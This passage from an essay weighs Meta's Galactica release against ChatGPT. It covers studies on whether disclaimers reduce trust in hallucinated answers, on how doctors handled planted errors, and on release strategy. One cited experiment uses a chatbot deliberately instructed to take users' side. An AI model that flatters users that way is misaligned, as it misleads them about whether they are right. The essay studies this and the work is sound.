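In August 2024 LeCun went further, saying that "the scientific publication system was not hurt by the availability of LLMs" and that they had helped. The later counts contradict the first claim, although LLMs have helped too. The counts also don't fit the gloomiest prediction, from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had called Galactica a possible "tipping point" for misinformation and an "epochal event". Most papers still have no invented references. Black himself was using language models in his research by 2024. He wanted new ethics rules for publishing and more research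 on the models, and did not ask anyone to slow that research down.

### The same flaw, a different welcome

LeCun has complained that the public treated ChatGPT like the "second coming of the messiah" (Nolan, *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*). Users soon noticed that ChatGPT also made things up, but it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

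If this was a double standard, Galactica's main critics didn't apply it. Marcus, in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, wrote that Galactica prevaricated like every other large language model he had seen. A post from his newsletter, which Communications of the ACM republished, said that ChatGPT made "all the same kinds of mistakes" as its predecessors. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* describes how other AI specialists also posted many of ChatGPT's failures. LeCun's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the press and the general public, who mostly forgave ChatGPT.

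OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to question false premises, which nobody had done for Galactica. OpenAI's launch post gave the example of a request about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT noticed such errors.

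The companies had also made different promises, with OpenAI presenting a chatbot for conversation and Meta a source of scientific knowledge. Some uses of a chatbot, such as writing a birthday poem, don't depend on the facts being right.

Ng thought that a less well-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway with Galactica. He mentioned Stability AI, which had received little criticism for releasing its image generator with few safeguards. He didn't think this was necessarily unfair, because a company's record matters and a large company can get many more people to adopt a technology. Lambert, by contrast, has called the backlash against Galactica overblown because there were no clear norms yet for language model demos.

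The comparison shows that people were inconsistent, but it doesn't show which judgment was wrong. Perhaps they should have judged Galactica less harshly or ChatGPT more strictly. Going by the number of people affected, ChatGPT's release needed the stronger justification, but its potential benefits were also far greater.

### Do disclaimers change what readers believe?

Meta and OpenAI both relied on written warnings. Meta warned on Galactica's website that there were "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output", even from models trained on high-quality data. Chatbots commonly display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". If such warnings worked well, the case for open release would be much stronger.

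A useful warning must do more than lower trust. In a hypothetical example, readers see 900 true answers and 100 false ones, and at first accept 80 per cent of each.

| | No warning | Warning that lowers trust in everything | Warning that helps readers tell answers apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 720 | 540 | 720 |
| False answers accepted | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| False share of what readers accept | 10% | 10% | 5% |

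With the first warning, readers avoid 20 errors but also reject 180 more true answers, and the answers they still believe are no more reliable than before.

Most of the experiments found an effect like that of the first warning, or no effect. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people solved problems with advice from a language model. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The reminder and the other aids tested made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally didn't make them better at deciding when to follow it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that hedged wording similarly made users less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate.

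In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), participants rated 18 answers to general questions, some genuine and some with minor or major hallucinations. A warning helped them detect the hallucinations without significantly lowering their ratings of genuine answers. But the experiment asked people to judge accuracy, which ordinary users may not stop to do.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual one-line warning. One group of American adults saw only "AI can make mistakes" below some health conversations with a chatbot. Four other groups first went through a series of cards, each explaining a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Some cards were specific to health, and some groups also learned how language models work.

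The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. People who had seen the cards also became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship. Their confidence about deciding when to rely on a chatbot averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

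Zhou and colleagues measured people's attitudes straight after the lesson and didn't test whether they could spot a false answer. Every group got either the usual short line or the cards, so the experiment also can't show whether the line is better than nothing. Perhaps most usefully, Zhou and colleagues found that among people who saw only the line, those who understood language models least trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards narrowed this gap in trust. A developer could show every new user something similar, but few would willingly sit through it.

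A warning can also change what people think of a model without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Those who saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less, but were about as convinced as the others that they were in the right. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Flattery may also be harder to resist than a scientific error, because people want to believe it. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the question of whether warnings about hallucination have the same weakness, but do not answer it.

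Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomised trial on clinical decisions and give the result in their title, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. In July, TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reported on a research review that also found warning labels might be a weak safeguard when an organisation offers an AI adviser.

Some companies have dropped their medical disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that this may be a way to win trust as the companies compete for users. If so, the companies expect the disclaimers to have at least some effect.

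On balance, a one-line disclaimer is poor protection, and Black was right not to rely on one. This weakens the case for a public demo or product more than the case for releasing weights to researchers, who have better sources of information about a model than a disclaimer.

### Does a scientific label raise trust?

Critics assumed that people would trust Galactica more because it was a model for science. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated how much they trusted short advisory texts. Texts on medicine and wellness averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI. But the texts themselves differed, so readers may have trusted the medical ones more because the advice in them was more sensible.

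The same study's results are often too weak to interpret. Respondents rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and the average was 3.12 for texts that had no disclaimer and 3.23 to 3.40 for texts that did, so many people were evidently guessing. Still, one respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, and trusted it more as a result.

A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would show the same false answer to two groups, telling one that it came from a general chatbot and the other that it came from a model trained on 48 million scientific documents. The experiments do support a narrower worry about the features of scientific writing. Reference links raised trust even when they were wrong, and a model for science produces references all the time.

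### Can experts spot the errors?

Releasing a model only to experts makes sense if they notice its mistakes. Black did, but he was looking for them. People who are trying to get work done may be less careful.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers had planted serious errors in the ChatGPT suggestions offered to one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. Their medical training and the AI course did not fully protect them from the errors.

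The trial had no group of medical students, so it can't show how much better the doctors did than beginners would have. The doctors probably have some advantage, since a reader who knows nothing about a subject can only judge whether an answer sounds right. But working habits also matter. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a model with planted misinformation to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. A professor who is short of time can make the same mistakes.

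A developer choosing early users should therefore consider what they will do with the answers, as well as what they know. A chemist who will run the reaction anyway is a safer user than an equally qualified chemist rushing to finish a review article, because the experiment can expose a wrong answer.

### Andrew Ng's middle course

A week after the Galactica launch, Ng said he supported the research and saw exciting uses for the model, but he also saw a risk of large-scale fakery. He would have preferred Meta to assess the model more thoroughly before releasing the demo. However, nobody had a robust way to weigh the benefits of such a model against its harms. He suggested limited-access trials in which outsiders would find out whether the model was useful, while developers would look for ways to reduce the harm and document their reasoning.

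This proposal addresses the strongest argument from each side, because outsiders would still find faults and false text would reach few people who couldn't recognise it as false.

Supporters of open release can reply that "more thorough assessment" has no clear stopping point, and that the developer would choose the testers. Both are real risks. Ng didn't say how much benefit would be enough, or who would decide. A developer could partly address these problems by announcing its release conditions in advance. For example, it could commit to opening the model to everyone once specialists find fewer than a set number of false claims in a random sample of 864 answers. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least see whether the developer kept to it.

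A developer can run a limited trial of a hosted demo and extend it gradually, but it can't really do the same with model weights, as the Llama leak showed. It can publish the paper at any time.

### "Someone else might"

Shah predicted in 2022 that big technology companies would keep releasing systems like Galactica because they can and because they feel they must, since "otherwise someone else might" (*MIT Technology Review*, quoted in Hasnain, 2022). A company that would lose sales by waiting has a motive to hurry, but it also needs to show that the release does more good than harm.

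Suppose a model would do *B* of good and *H* of harm, and that with probability *q* another developer would soon release an equivalent model, with the same effects, whatever the first one did. Then the first developer's release changes the world by

$$(1-q)(B-H)$$

If *B* is 40, *H* is 60 and *q* is 90 per cent, the result is −2 instead of −20, so the release does much less harm but is still harmful. A developer can't subtract the harm that would have happened anyway and still count all the good, because a rival's model would have done that good as well.

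The argument can succeed if people would otherwise use a worse model from a rival. If the first developer's model is better for the world by *D*, releasing it adds *qD* to the total. With *D* at 5, this is 4.5, and the result becomes +2.5. So a company that says "someone else will release it" should be able to explain why its model is safer or more accurate than the rival's, and why people would switch to it.

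Galactica's team could hardly have claimed this. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later, so *q* turned out to be very high. But it was better at rejecting false premises, and Galactica did nothing to replace it.

Even if a developer is certain that somebody else will publish similar weights in 12 months, waiting can be worthwhile if journals and universities know what is coming and use the time to prepare. The developer could inform them by publishing the paper before the weights.
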